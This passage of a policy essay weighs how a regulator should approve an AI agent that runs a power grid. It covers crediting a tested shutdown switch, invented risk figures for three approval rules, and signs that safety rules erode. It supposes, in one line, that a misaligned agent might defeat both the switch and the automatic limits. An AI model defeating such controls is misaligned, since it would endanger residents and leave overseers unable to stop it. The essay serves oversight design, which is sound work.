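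But a regulator can withhold credit without hiding anything. It could say, "The switch passed all ten drills. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and we have not relied on it in approving this system." This gives people the evidence and separates it from the decision about how much risk to allow.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to an accurately reported error rate. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent sided with the patient, but 48.8 percent did so when they also learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. The participants were assigning blame after the fact, so the result is only indirect evidence of how officials would treat a failure rate in an approval. It does suggest that publishing the accurate rate is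 worth trying before anyone considers distorting it.

### Deciding the grid case

The regulator should reject the application as written. The planned power cut earns no credit under any rule, because the generators would keep the agent running for two days. Suppose the company then returns with automatic limits at each power station and a switch that blocks the agent's instructions.

The table applies three of the rules, using invented figures. The regulator will accept at most one blackout a century from this cause. With all five original requirements in place, the agent develops a dangerous fault once every ten years, and the automatic limits fail to contain one fault in ten. The figures cover accidental faults and assume the safeguards fail independently.

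| Rule | Evidence required | Deployment allowed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the switch | Six months of alignment testing, a twelve-month trial and independent tests of the automatic limits | The whole region, with all five requirements still in force | One blackout in 100 years if the switch never works, or in 1,000 if it fails one time in ten |
| Partial credit up to the tested limit | The same alignment and limit tests, plus ten clean unannounced drills in the first eight months of the trial | The whole region after eight months of trial instead of twelve | One in about 190 years if the switch fails 26 percent of the time, or in 50 if it never works |
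| Cap on authority | Six weeks of alignment testing, and proof that the grid could cope if the agent misused every power station it controls | A few power stations, while people schedule the rest | One in about 330 years |

The partial-credit row assumes the shorter trial doubles the number of dangerous faults. If the switch works as well as it did in the drills, the risk stays within the limit. If it doesn't, the region gets twice as many blackouts as the regulator was willing to accept. The company would gain four months of revenue while residents bore most of that risk, so the regulator should refuse this credit.

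The last row assumes that the shorter testing triples the number of dangerous faults, and that a fault has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout despite the cap. That chance depends mainly on whether engineers have correctly worked out what the agent could do with its few power stations and through any other software it can influence.

The regulator should start with the cap, which lets the company begin earning money while the human schedulers keep their skills by running most of the grid. If the company wants to extend the agent to the whole region, it should complete the full testing and trial, with no reduction for having the switch. A misaligned agent might defeat both the switch and the limits, which is another reason to require full alignment testing before giving it more authority.

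Under either approval, the company would have to keep the blocking switch and submit to unannounced drills. It would need a new approval to replace the AI model, and it couldn't reassign the human schedulers while the agent was in service. The regulator should also require the company to remove the clause capping its liability at one year's fees.

### Signs that a rule is eroding

A rule can remain on paper while officials and companies gradually stop following it. A regulator should look for these changes:

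- **Applicants compare themselves with the last approval instead of the original standard.** US nuclear regulators let their population limit slip this way at Zion.
- **Small concessions add up.** Each request looks harmless, but nobody calculates their combined effect. The NRC's guidance tells reviewers to track the cumulative change in risk.
- **Temporary exceptions become routine.** The company renews a short suspension of human approval every month because it never has enough schedulers.
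- **Human reviewers almost never refuse anything.** The agent may have improved, or each reviewer may now have too many instructions to read. The regulator can find out by inserting a few bad instructions that the power stations will ignore.
- **Drills become easier.** Staff learn the date beforehand, or managers leave failed drills out of the published rate because the conditions were "unrealistic".
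- **Officials extend an expiry date without new tests.** They may explain that the region can no longer manage without the agent.

Some changes that seem to weaken safeguards may be justified. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC wants to remove the expiry date from standard design approvals, cut routine reporting and allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The agency's chairman says the changes would maintain strong safety margins and reflect current knowledge and operating experience. According to the NRC, another rule lets applicants use earlier reactor authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War to show that their designs are safe.

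An unchanged reactor design may not need a new review just because a date has passed, and experience with one reactor can be good evidence about another of the same design. Both arguments are weak for the grid agent because the company wants to replace its model. A successful drill at another data centre would also be weak evidence that this region's control room could stop this agent at three in the morning.
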